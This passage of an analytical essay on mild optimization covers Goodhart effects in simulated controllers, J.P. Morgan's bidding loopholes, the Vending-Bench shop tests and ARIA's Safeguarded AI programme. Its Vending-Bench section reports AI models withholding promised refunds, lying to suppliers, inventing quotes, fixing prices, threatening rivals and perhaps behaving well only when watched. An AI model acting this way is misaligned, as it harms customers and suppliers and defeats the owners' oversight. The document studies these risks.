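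Even when errors are light-tailed, maximizing can be unsafe if the errors depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which mediocre options have noisy scores, while very good and very bad ones have accurate scores. The most extreme scores then come from mediocre options, even though the errors average zero at every level of true value. They also tested two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, but the researchers think the errors probably depend on the quality of the answers.

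### Where heavy tails could appear

Many engineered systems minimize a cost, which limits how much better a solution can look than it is. A schedule for power plants cannot cost less than zero, so the solver can underestimate its cost by at most the full cost. The schedule can still cause a blackout, but that is a rare hidden cost and does not make the score extreme.

Scores with no natural ceiling are more exposed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. Ratios can cause the same problem. If a cooling controller scores settings by the cooling delivered per kilowatt-hour, an electricity meter that wrongly reads almost zero will make some settings look thousands of times more efficient than they are. Forecasts that compound can also cause it. A model that overestimates an epidemic's daily growth by five percentage points will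 exaggerate the number of cases after 60 days about twentyfold, and will therefore exaggerate the number of infections a lockdown would prevent.

Verified bounds can cut off these tails. A checker can reject a meter reading that is physically impossible, and the size of the population caps any forecast of infections. If such a check limited the ten extreme errors in the table to 10 points each, those options would still take the top places, but their true values would again affect which came first. The winner would be worth about 1.1, almost the same as a pick from the top 10%. With a 1-point limit, the winner would be worth about 2.3, and maximizing would be clearly better again.

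Capping the score itself is riskier. Kwa and colleagues point out that if a trading agent's reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, the agent has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one. A check on the agent's positions would limit the loss, and the objective would still count all of it.

### Three simulated controllers

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measured how much restraint hurts and helps performance when the objective is wrong. They used reinforcement learning in simulators, where they could train each controller on a flawed reward and then score it on the intended reward.

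| | Insulin dosing | Epidemic control | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the controller sets | Insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes | The level of lockdown restrictions | The speed of some self-driving cars where a ramp joins a highway |
| Proxy objective | Puts the cost of insulin first | Leaves out the political cost of some decisions | Average speed of all cars |
| True objective | A standard measure of the patient's health risk | Includes the political cost | Average commute time |
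| Base policy | Imitates a tuned conventional insulin controller | Imitates hand-written strategies and real governments' strategies | Imitates a standard model of human driving |

In each case, the proxy and the true objective agree fairly well as long as the controller behaves like the base. In ordinary traffic, for example, faster cars mean shorter journeys. But the unrestrained traffic controller raised the average speed by keeping a car stopped on the ramp. Cars on the highway moved faster because no one could merge, and the drivers stuck behind the stopped car never arrived.

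To restrain a controller, Laidlaw and colleagues subtracted a penalty from its proxy reward. The penalty grows as the controller's behaviour departs from the base's:

```
maximize   proxy reward − λ · √χ²

χ² = average of (p/b) − 1 over what the controller does
```

Here, p is how often the controller reaches a given situation and takes a given action there, b is how often the base does so, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers trained a second neural network to tell the controller's behaviour from the base's and used it to estimate p/b.

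Developers of language models usually penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which averages the logarithm of p/b. The difference matters for rare actions. If the base takes an action once in a billion times and the controller takes it once in 10,000, the KL divergence is only about 0.001, but χ² is 10. If that action were mistakenly scored at one million, it would add 100 to the controller's average score for almost no KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that a controller can exploit heavy-tailed errors in this way while its KL divergence stays close to zero. A quantilizer with q = 10% could take the action at most once in 100 million times, and its χ² would be 9.

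### What restraint gained

The table shows each controller's median result on the true objective across five training runs. Results closer to zero are better, and insulin and traffic results are in thousands. The restrained controllers use the χ² penalty at the strength that worked best.

| Controller | Insulin dosing | Epidemic control | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
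| Trained on the proxy, unrestrained | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| Trained on the proxy, restrained | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true objective | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

Unrestrained training made results about 8 times worse than the base for insulin, 2.4 times worse for the epidemic and 25 times worse for traffic. Restrained training did better than the base in all three. The restrained controllers scored lower on the proxy than the unrestrained ones, but they lost nothing of value, because the unrestrained controllers' higher proxy scores came with worse results.

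The restrained controllers still did worse than controllers trained on the true objective, though such training is only possible when that objective is known. They made 86% of the possible improvement over the base for insulin and 84% for traffic, but only 11% for the epidemic, where a KL penalty on the situations alone achieved 21%. The best epidemic strategies may have been so different from anything in the base that staying close to it ruled them out.

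Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the true gain. It depends on r, the correlation between the proxy and the true objective under the base, and it measures both gains in standard deviations under the base:

```
true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r
```

This guarantee depends on a correlation, whereas a quantilizer limits hidden harm without assuming one. It is also conservative. When scores follow a bell curve, a pick from the top 10% raises the score by 1.75 standard deviations with a χ² of 9, and the formula guarantees an improvement in the true result only if r is above about 0.81. In the example with 1,000 options and equal spreads, r is 0.71, so the formula guarantees no improvement, even though the pick raises the true result by 1.2 on average.

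The χ² penalty also avoids the weakness Carey found in weighted sums of score and resemblance to human choices. It would be infinite if the controller settled on a single action from a continuous range, so the controller has to keep some of the variety in the base's actions.

### Small changes that add up

Penalizing each action separately worked much less well. For insulin, controllers trained this way scored −73.4 or −74.8, depending on the penalty, slightly worse than the base. A controller can give only a little less insulin than the base in each dose, but over many doses the patient's glucose rises far above the healthy range. Penalizing the situations the controller reaches discourages this drift, because the base rarely lets glucose get so high.

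Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost any penalty based only on single actions can let a controller improve its penalized score while doing worse than the base on the true objective. The same drift could affect a controller that adjusts a cooling plant every five minutes. Engineers would learn little about slow changes in water temperature or wear by comparing its individual settings with the old controller's. They would need to compare the conditions the plant reaches over days or months.

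### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The results above use the penalty strength that scored best on the true objective. An operator who cannot measure that objective has no way to find that strength. This table shows the results at other strengths of the same χ² penalty.

| Strength of the penalty | Insulin dosing | Epidemic control | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the best | −55.2 | −27.16 | −1.35 |
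| Best | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |
| 2.5 times the best | −50.9 | −11.65 | −1.38 |
| 5 times the best | −113.3 | −12.02 | −1.85 |
| Base policy, for comparison | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |

In two of the three tests, the best penalty strength was close to a disastrous one. Halving it in the epidemic test led to a result more than twice as bad as the base. In the traffic test, the median at half strength looks fine, but the five runs varied so much that at least one must have failed badly.

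Choosing a stronger penalty than seems necessary is an obvious precaution, and a penalty 2.5 times the best strength reduced performance only slightly. At five times the best strength, the traffic controller lost most of its improvement over the base, the epidemic controller lost nearly all of its improvement, and the insulin controller did worse than the base. A stronger penalty should bring a controller closer to the base, so the insulin controller's training probably failed in some other way. An operator would need to test the finished controller whatever strength they chose.

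### Stopping the training early

Another way to limit optimization is to stop training before the proxy and the true objective diverge. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule for when to stop. The paper treats each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Each objective is a direction in that space, and the angle between two directions shows how far the objectives disagree. When the angle is zero, both objectives rank every policy the same way.

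The user has to supply θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true objective. After each training step, the rule divides the gain in the proxy by the distance the policy moved. Training stops when this ratio falls below sin θ times the largest ratio the proxy allows. That threshold is half of the maximum for θ = 30° and about 9% of it for θ = 5°, so training continues longer with the smaller angle.

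The reasoning is that training first improves the proxy directly, then reaches the limits of which policies are possible and has to change direction. After each turn, the proxy improves less for the same distance moved, and the movement is more likely to lead away from the true objective. The rule stops training when going further would make the result worse for at least one objective within the angle θ of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping there gives the best worst-case result along the path, provided that progress slows steadily. If it doesn't, the rule may stop too soon, but it still prevents the true result from falling. If θ is too small, the rule may give no protection.

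Unlike an optimality gap, Karwowski's rule accounts for how wrong the score could be. But its training begins with random actions rather than trusted practice, so the guarantee doesn't establish whether the result is better than what people already do.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on randomly generated objectives in small artificial worlds, such as grids with up to 14 squares on each side. Without the rule, the true result rose and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 data points. The rule prevented every such fall but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true objective.

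That is a large loss to accept as a precaution, because in about four fifths of the cases there was no fall to prevent. If stopping early lost 10% of the reward in each of those cases, it would have to save an average of 42% in the rest to make up for the loss. Karwowski and colleagues accept that ordinary training can produce a better true result, and they recommend their method mainly where avoiding such a fall is essential.

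### Choosing among a language model's answers

Laidlaw and colleagues ran a fourth test on a language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true objective. The base model scored 16.37 on the true objective. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best χ² penalty raised it slightly to 16.94, and with the best KL penalty to 16.81. Another AI model compared the answers directly and, in the median run, preferred the χ²-trained model's answers to the base model's in 53% of cases. The median with a KL penalty was 51.5%, but one of its five runs won only 12% of comparisons.

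A developer can also leave the model unchanged, generate several answers and pick one by score. Taking the best of n answers already limits hidden harm, because it makes any answer at most n times as likely as it was under the model. The best of ten therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 10%, but it raises the score by only 1.54 standard deviations if scores follow a bell curve. Drawing one at random from the top ten of 100 answers keeps the same limit and raises the score by about 1.7 standard deviations. It also takes ten times as much computing, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much computing each answer takes.

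### What the simulations leave out

The results from the three controllers show that restraint can help a great deal, but they give little evidence of how often it is needed, because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training mainly so that the unrestrained controllers would exploit the proxy. Karwowski's tests give a less selective estimate because they use randomly generated objectives, but designers don't choose the objective for a device like an insulin pump at random.

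The flaws were also easy to find. Medical reviewers would reject a proxy that puts the price of insulin above the patient's health, and a test drive would reveal a car that never leaves the ramp. The tests did not compare restraint with ordinary safety limits, such as a minimum dose when glucose is high or a maximum waiting time on the ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues object that such limits only move the difficulty from writing a good objective to writing good constraints. The objection is fair where the harms are unknown, but engineers could have specified these two limits in advance. A limit on waiting time would do little harm in normal traffic, while a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour can also block useful changes, as it may have done in the epidemic.

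However, the simulations may understate one advantage of staying close to the base. Each controller was trained and tested in the same simulator, so it never faced conditions that the simulator got wrong. Real patients skip meals, exercise and wear faulty sensors, and people obey a lockdown less the longer it lasts. A simulator is more likely to be accurate in situations that doctors or governments have already met, and a restrained controller tends to stay in those situations.

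The true objectives are also only formulas. The health measure is based on glucose, and average commute time doesn't count crashes. A controller could do well on these measures and still cause harm that nobody in the experiment would see.

The loss from holding back also depends on whose costs and benefits are counted. An insurer that paid for a patient's insulin, but not for the complications of going without it, would find the restrained controller more expensive, while the patient would get nearly all the benefit.

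## Maximizing profit inside market rules: electricity bids and a simulated shop

The insulin and traffic controllers did harm because their designers gave them a poor score to optimize. Profit accurately measures what a firm's owners want, but some ways of raising it only take money from other people. Residual danger is unusually high here because a loophole that moves money from customers to a firm always raises the firm's profit, so a strong search for profit will tend to find it. A hidden flaw in a delivery route, by contrast, might not make the route look cheaper.

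J.P. Morgan's electricity traders found several such loopholes between 2010 and 2012. In 2026, language models did similar things when a testing company told them to maximize the balance of a simulated shop.

### How J.P. Morgan's bids worked

When J.P. Morgan bought the failing bank Bear Stearns in 2008, it also acquired the right to sell power from several old gas-fired plants in southern California, for a rent of about $170 million a year. To gain experience before it took control of those plants, it rented two more at Huntington Beach from January 2010. These two cost about $45 per MWh to run, while the day-ahead price averaged $30–35, so California's grid operator rarely chose them. They lost money for eight months. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how a new way of bidding then made them very profitable.

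The bids exploited make-whole payments, which raise a plant's income to the costs its owner stated in the bid. If the operator selects a plant that bid $50 per MWh and the market price turns out to be $30, the operator pays the plant the remaining $20. The stated costs can be higher than what the plant spends. In California, an owner could state up to twice the estimated real cost of running a plant at its lowest stable output.

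J.P. Morgan stated the maximum cost, which for one plant was $8,199 an hour for the first 91 MWh, or about $90 per MWh. It offered all output above that level at −$30 per MWh, the lowest price allowed, which meant it would pay the operator to take the power. At a full output of about 225 MWh, the hour seemed to cost $8,199 − 134 × $30 = $4,179, or less than $19 per MWh. The operator's unit commitment software minimizes stated costs, so it often selected the plant.

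On the day, J.P. Morgan offered to buy back the extra output at about 120% of the day-ahead price. The software usually accepted and scheduled the plant to run at its minimum output. The make-whole payment formula included a factor for how much of the extra output a plant had delivered. This factor was now zero, so the −$30 offers, which would otherwise have reduced the payment, largely dropped out of the formula. Under the formula, J.P. Morgan also received the full stated cost of the minimum output on top of the market revenue for the same power.

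| | One plant, 22 September 2010 | Both plants, September 2010 to March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Market revenue after buying back output | $71,962 | $21.9 million |
| Gas and other running costs | $106,567 | $29.5 million |
| Loss at market prices | $34,605 | $7.6 million |
| Make-whole payments | $159,987 | $34.6 million |
| Profit before rent | $125,382 | $27.0 million |

Roughly $7.6 million of the make-whole payments covered the extra cost of running plants that the market did not need. The other $27 million was a transfer from electricity customers to J.P. Morgan. The bank's staff estimated in October 2010 that similar bids for all its California plants could bring in $1.5–2.0 billion by 2018, after rent and running costs.

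### Twelve strategies and a settlement

FERC investigated twelve bidding strategies in California and the Midwest, and J.P. Morgan began ten of them while the investigation was under way. One worked because the California software evaluated each day's bids separately. J.P. Morgan offered power at −$30 per MWh for the last hours of one day, then at $999 for the first two hours of the next, when the market price was about $12. A large plant cannot stop instantly, so the software had to keep buying power while the plant's output came down. From April to mid-June 2011, the plants earned about $20 million more than they cost to run.

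Two attempts in the Midwest failed. In October 2010, after the market software had selected a plant in Michigan for the last four hours of a day, J.P. Morgan changed the plant's stated minimum running time from 4 hours to 20 and raised its price for most of the next day to $1,000. This would have brought in about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas, but an employee of MISO, the grid operator, noticed and intervened. In the other attempt, J.P. Morgan alternated between low and high bids every hour. MISO's software withheld make-whole payments while the plant was changing its output, and J.P. Morgan lost $139,000 that day.

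J.P. Morgan settled in July 2013 for $410 million, paying a $285 million penalty and returning $125 million in profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied that it had broken the law. It also gave up claims for further payments, which Husch Blackwell's *Another Shoe Drops as FERC Settles JP Morgan Investigation* says were reportedly worth more than $250 million.

Almost all of these bids would have passed a verifier that checked them against the written market rules. The law firm notes that FERC cited only one known breach of those rules, the false running time in Michigan. JD Supra's *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices* says that the California bids appeared consistent with the operator's rules and that the payment formulas were entirely objective. FERC instead relied on a general ban on manipulation, which depends on the bidder's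 intent.

### What a quantilizer would have given up

Suppose J.P. Morgan had used software that drew each day's bids from the most profitable 1% of ordinary bids, and that 1 in 10,000 ordinary bids exploited the formula. The quantilizer would then have chosen such a bid at most 1% of the time:

```
0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01
```

In the 184 days from 8 September 2010 to 10 March 2011, the two Huntington Beach plants made about $147,000 a day. At a rate of 1%, the software would have exploited the formula on about two of those days and earned roughly $270,000. J.P. Morgan would have given up almost $27 million, minus the little that honest bids had been earning. Customers would have avoided about $34 million in make-whole payments, which is more than J.P. Morgan would have lost, because the exploit wasted money as well as transferring it.

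A firm has no financial reason to adopt such a rule voluntarily. It would lose nearly all the profit, and the savings would go to customers it may never deal with directly. J.P. Morgan also had to pay its rent whether or not the plants earned anything. A company with thin margins, such as a parcel carrier, would find it even harder to give up the profit.

A regulator would also have trouble requiring mild optimization, because it sees the bids but not the distribution they were drawn from. A firm that exploited the formula on three days out of 184 could say those bids came up by chance. If the regulator can recognise exploitative bids, it might as well forbid them instead of requiring mild optimization.

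The guarantee also depends on where the ordinary bids come from. If the firm updated its base from its own recent bids and half of those already exploited the formula, the top 1% would contain only bids that exploit it. Bids collected from many firms before anyone discovered the loophole would be safer.

Loopholes that span several days are another problem. Suppose 1% of ordinary bids are priced at −$30 late in the evening and another 1% at $999 after midnight. If firms choose the two independently, the harmful combination appears once in 10,000 pairs of days. Separate draws with q = 1% could make each half up to 100 times as likely, so the guarantee would not rule out the combination occurring every time. One draw over both days would limit it to 1%, but the firm would have to plan the second day before knowing the first day's results.

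### A language model runs a shop

Vending-Bench tests whether a language model can run a vending machine business for a simulated year. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, created it. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model has to manage stock, prices, supplier negotiations and daily fees, and deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money the model has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

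In February 2026, Andon Labs reported results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance after a year. It started with $500 and finished with an average of $8,017.59, according to the website Claude World. That was 46% more than the $5,478.16 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro made.

Some of that money came from deceiving customers and suppliers. Opus 4.6 promised customers refunds that it did not pay, and its review of the year listed "refund avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. It got a 40% discount from one supplier after saying it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, though it was also ordering from their competitors. It also quoted rival prices that no supplier had offered.

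In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs had several models run competing machines at the same location and let them email one another. Opus 4.6 persuaded all three competitors to fix prices at $2.50 and $3.00. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that when a rival ran out of a product, Opus 4.6 raised its own price by 75%.

The evidence has an important limit: the model had indicated that it knew this was a simulation, so it might have behaved better with real customers. But a company could not rely on that, because a model might mistake real customers for simulated ones and treat them the same way.

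### Whether honest models earn less

Misconduct and profit did not always go together in later tests. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price-fixing agreements but showed none of its predecessors' other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. It earned much less than Opus 4.7, but most of its problems had nothing to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, accepted prices about twice as high and often left its machine mostly empty.

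Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the opposite result. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing, and it still finished last. GPT-5.5 never accepted its proposals. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

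In a July 2026 Arena round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Some press reports confuse this contest with the version without rivals, in which Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182. All three models paid $1.50 for a bottled drink. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026).

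Suppose 300 customers all buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. At the $2.15 price floor, which takes money from customers, each seller makes 100 × $0.65 = $65. If one seller drops to $2.14, it makes 300 × $0.64 = $192 by taking sales from the others.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. These counts are a poor measure of harm because customers benefit when a cartel breaks up.

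Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, nearly six times Opus 5's record. If that strategy is honest, these models have far more to gain from running the shop well than from withholding refunds. This weakens the claim that restraint has to cost much here, though that gap may narrow as models get better at running the shop.

### Milder instructions

The easiest way to ask for less optimization is to change the instruction. Anthropic reported in a risk report that Opus 4.6 manipulated or deceived others when pushed to optimize a narrow goal, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. In the commentary video *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, Papirus relays the company's advice to take more care with this model than with earlier ones when prompting it to optimize single-mindedly.

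Nobody seems to have published a Vending-Bench comparison of the same model with and without the demand to do whatever it takes. The closest evidence comes from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which reports that a clear instruction not to use coercion reduced the worst behaviour in a different benchmark. That instruction limits how the model may behave but still lets it pursue profit as hard as before within that limit.

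Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small, real shop in the company's office for about a month. Its instruction was milder: to make profits by stocking popular products. The model was older and the customers were Anthropic's employees, so the results can't show what effect the milder wording had. The web page *Andon Labs* quotes a harsher prompt that Andon Labs gave Claude Mythos Preview, threatening less profitable agents with shutdown.

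Quantilizing the model's behaviour would be harder than changing its instructions. A run takes 3,000–6,000 messages, so a separate draw for each message would leave no useful guarantee. The alternative is to draw once from complete simulated years, but this is safe only if the base rarely colludes. If a model forms cartels in a third of its ordinary runs, as Opus 4.8 did in the separate simulations, a draw from the top 10% of runs could form one every time. Even a draw from the top half could form one up to two thirds of the time. A model with a milder instruction might make a better base, but its collusion rate would have to be measured first.

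### Solvers and open-ended agents

A solver that schedules power plants can only set the variables its programmers listed, such as which plants run and how much they produce. J.P. Morgan's bids were nearly as restricted, because they consisted of prices and a few facts about each plant. The traders still found loopholes, but the market rules limited how much each loophole could pay. With a price cap of $1,000 per MWh, a 225 MW plant could collect at most about $5.4 million for a day's output. A regulator can calculate that maximum in advance and reduce it by lowering the cap.

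A language model that can write emails has far more options. It can lie to a supplier, threaten a competitor or propose a cartel without anyone having listed these actions for it. Its messages can also lead other people or programs to act, with effects that the shop's accounts would not record. Opus 4.8, for example, warned a rival to restore its agreed prices or lose a price war.

A small task does not limit the harm such an agent can do. The simulated shop starts with $500 and sells drinks for a few dollars, yet in one run Opus 4.8 sent more than $9,000 to a supplier for an overpriced "membership". The shop's owner bore that loss. An agent with the same tools and access to customers' data or a company's bank account could do much more harm to others. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents being tested on limited tasks reached real systems outside their test environments.

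The ceiling on harm, H, therefore depends on what the agent has access to. A company can lower it by letting the agent pay only approved suppliers, up to $200 a day, and email only those suppliers and its own customers. The agent could still lie to a supplier, but it could no longer propose a cartel or send $9,000 to a stranger. These limits make the agent more like a solver, but the company loses the deals it might have made with unapproved suppliers.

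### Better rules, monitoring and penalties

Critics of mild optimization can point out that simpler remedies stopped J.P. Morgan. California's grid operator corrected the flawed formula in 2011 and recalculated earlier payments. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) reported that power traders would have to return $52 million. The correction cost honest generators nothing, whereas a quantilizer would have made every generator's bids less profitable, even harmless ones.

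Rule changes alone were too slow. J.P. Morgan's bids led the grid operators to request five urgent rule changes. FERC approved all five, but the traders kept finding new strategies. FERC argued that no list of prohibited acts could be complete, so it also relied on penalties for any deliberate manipulation and on specialists at each grid operator, who monitored the market and reported the suspicious bids.

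Penalties work only if detection is likely enough. A firm that expects to make $125 million from a scheme, and to pay $410 million if caught, comes out ahead on average when the chance of detection is below 125/410, or about 30%. Detection was fairly likely in these markets because the operators receive every bid and can see who profits. A private negotiation between two shops leaves much less evidence for outsiders.

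The same approach can work for AI agents if their owners are liable for what the agents do. The owner can record every message an agent sends, which is harder with human employees, and search the records for price agreements or made-up quotes. A vending business rarely needs to contact its competitors, so reviewing every message to them would take little time. TechRepublic also recommends that people approve decisions above a set threshold and that the agent have a working way to refer problems to them.

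Monitoring could also change what the models do, but perhaps only where they expect it. Opus 4.8 rejected one price-fixing proposal as risky and probably against the rules, and Andon Labs thought the model avoided misconduct mainly for fear of the consequences. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud but was willing to lie and collude. Andon Labs suggested that Fable 5's limits might depend on how easily others could detect the behaviour, but warned against reading too much into one test. If the suggestion is right, an agent whose company checks only its payments could keep honest accounts but still lie in its emails.

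## The UK Safeguarded AI programme and the pressure to compete

Fines and monitoring can make a firm show restraint even when it would earn more without it. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research with public money, tried to remove this conflict between restraint and profit. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to build AI systems that have mathematical safety guarantees and also outperform operators' existing methods, so that companies would want to use them without being forced. The intended test cases included grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials.

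### Three claims to refute

The programme's first director, David Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, organized the plan around three objections that he hoped to disprove.

| Objection | Demonstration that would disprove it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and safety specifications for their own fields |
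| An AI system that provably meets such a specification would not be economically competitive | A learned controller, tested in simulation, with verified safety bounds and better performance and resilience than uncertified ones |
| Nobody would use such a system, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead | An organization that keeps one running in practice |

Dalrymple called the central piece of the design a gatekeeper. Advanced AI would help people write a mathematical model of the equipment and its surroundings, then search for a proof that a controller stays within verified bounds. A much simpler program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it, though people would still have to audit the mathematical model.

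One of his example specifications limits the probability that a controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A grid controller could satisfy this and still fail to prevent a blackout that was already developing, so an operator would need a separate performance requirement.

Dalrymple wanted the programme to demonstrate by its end, in at least one field, that AI could improve both the performance and the robustness of existing operations. Requiring both rules out a controller that is very safe because it does very little, and one that saves money by running equipment closer to its limits.

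### Fields with a controller to beat

In August 2024, ARIA invited companies and researchers to propose applications. Its call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), gives seven criteria that a suitable field was likely to meet:

- test problems that range from simple to very complex
- science that experts already understand, so that the difficulty lies in the number of moving parts
- behaviour that small differences in starting conditions do not swamp
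- a need for trust that has kept AI out so far
- data without systematic bias, or a plan for dealing with it
- potential value of billions of pounds
- an existing controller or forecasting method to compare results with

The existing controller provides a baseline, and its past decisions could also have served as a base distribution for a quantilizer. But current practice may be easy to improve on. Suppose a supply chain costs £100 million a year to run, and a verified controller would cut this to £96 million and an uncertified one to £94 million. The verified controller would cut existing costs by 4%, but a firm that chose it would spend £2 million a year more than it would with the uncertified one. The demonstration planned for the second objection would have been a stricter test, provided the uncertified controllers in it were good.

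The criteria also favoured fields where verified bounds should work best. If experts understand a system well and can predict its behaviour, they are less likely to leave an important harm out of the model. A success in such a field would have been weak evidence that verified bounds would work for an AI agent that negotiates by email.

### A fast controller with a cautious backup

Dalrymple would let a controller take the best option it can find, as long as the verifier approves it, rather than limit it to mild optimization. He pairs this high-performance controller with a backup that takes over when verification fails. The backup performs worse but has stronger guarantees that it will meet the safety specification in a wider range of situations. Google's cooling system similarly keeps conventional control rules in reserve.

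A backup controller can lose much less performance than mild optimization that is always on, because it loses performance only while it is running. If the backup performs 10% worse than the main controller and runs 1% of the time, the average loss is 0.1%. It would have to run 20% of the time to lose as much as a mild optimizer that always performs 2% worse. The actual loss could be larger if verification tends to fail on the busiest days, when good decisions are worth the most.

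The backup also depends on the verifier to detect the danger. If the verifier missed a flaw, as in the opening example of the 1,000 schedules, the main controller could choose a flawed schedule every day and the backup would never start. Dalrymple's plan partly addresses this with a monitor that compares sensor readings with the model while the system runs, though it would not detect a harm that no sensor measures. If a transformer were hotter than the model predicted, for example, the monitor could flag the difference before anyone knew the cause.

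ARIA funded Kosoy, who devised the method for quantilizing over repeated decisions. But Kosoy's project, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", was part of a *Safeguarded AI* theory group with a different task, defining languages for models, specifications and proofs.

### A race between two players

Dalrymple wanted competitive applications partly because he hoped to slow a race towards dangerous AI. He modelled that race as a game in an appendix to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024). Each of two players can use advanced AI only inside verified systems for T years, or go ahead with mainstream AI. The verified systems earn a share α0 of what unconstrained AI would earn in those years, and the full amount afterwards. The share of total value that a player keeps by using them is then:

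```
α = α0 · (1 − γ^T) + γ^T
  = 1 − (1 − α0) · (1 − γ^T)

γ = 1/1.0533
```

Here γ is the yearly discount factor on returns, based on a US interest rate of 5.33%. With T = 10 years, γ^T is 0.595. Dalrymple's estimate for a successful programme is α0 = 16.9%, which gives α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 66%.

He assumes that verified systems have a 0.6% chance of causing an accident that leaves both players with nothing, while mainstream AI has a 50% chance. A player who holds back while the other races has a 5% chance of winning. The loser of a mainstream race gets 10% of what the winner gets. If both hold back, the loser gets at least 99%, because the design is meant to share the benefits. The table shows each player's expected payoff, where 1 is the value of winning with mainstream AI and avoiding an accident.

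| Player's own choice | Rival uses verified systems | Rival uses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Verified systems | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51 comes mostly from a 95% chance of winning multiplied by a 50% chance of avoiding an accident. A player who expects the rival to hold back does better by holding back too, since 0.66 is more than 0.51, but one who expects the rival to race does better by racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

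With these numbers, mutual restraint is stable whenever α is above about 51%. If the restricted period lasts ten years, α is 59% even when verified systems earn nothing during it. Dalrymple describes the conditions for cooperation as less than 15 years of restraint and more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value. (At the full 15 years, his own parameters require about 9%.)

A reader commenting on *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a LessWrong post about the plan, doubted that anyone would accept a "95% safety tax" without worldwide enforcement. Part of this objection holds in the model, because mutual racing remains stable even if verified systems sacrifice no value. A player whose rival races then gets 0.10 for holding back and 0.28 for racing. Better technology can make cooperation worthwhile, but each player still needs a reason to believe that the other will cooperate.

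### What a 2% loss does in the model

Mild optimization that loses 2% of performance for ten years corresponds to α0 = 98%, which gives α = 99.2%, a loss of 0.8% of the total value. Restricting AI to verified systems loses about 34%, some 40 times as much. If players did both, and mild optimization took 2% off the verified systems' returns, α would fall only from 66.3% to 66.2%. Anyone willing to accept the restriction would therefore have little reason to reject mild optimization because of the value it loses.

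The next table shows how much these results depend on Dalrymple's assumptions. Each cell compares the payoffs from holding back and from racing when the rival holds back. The last column keeps the 0.6% accident probability, which mild optimization would not automatically achieve.

| Assumption changed | Verified systems, α0 = 16.9% | 2% loss, α0 = 98% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 against 0.51 | 0.98 against 0.52 |
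| Mainstream AI has a 20% chance of an accident | 0.66 against 0.79 | 0.98 against 0.81 |
| Players discount the future at 10% a year | 0.48 against 0.50 | 0.98 against 0.52 |
| Loser gets 10% even if both hold back | 0.36 against 0.48 | 0.54 against 0.48 |

Any one of these changes makes mutual restraint unstable for the verified systems. The accident probability is especially uncertain. Dalrymple chose 50% to represent minimal confidence either way, and restraint becomes unstable if the figure is below about 34%. With a 2% loss, restraint stays stable under each of these changes, and the accident probability would have to fall to about 2% to make it unstable.

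The formula for α is based on the assumption that an accident is exactly as bad as earning nothing from AI. If an accident is much worse than that, the lost returns matter less by comparison, and restraint is worth more than the table shows.

### Why one firm can still face ruin

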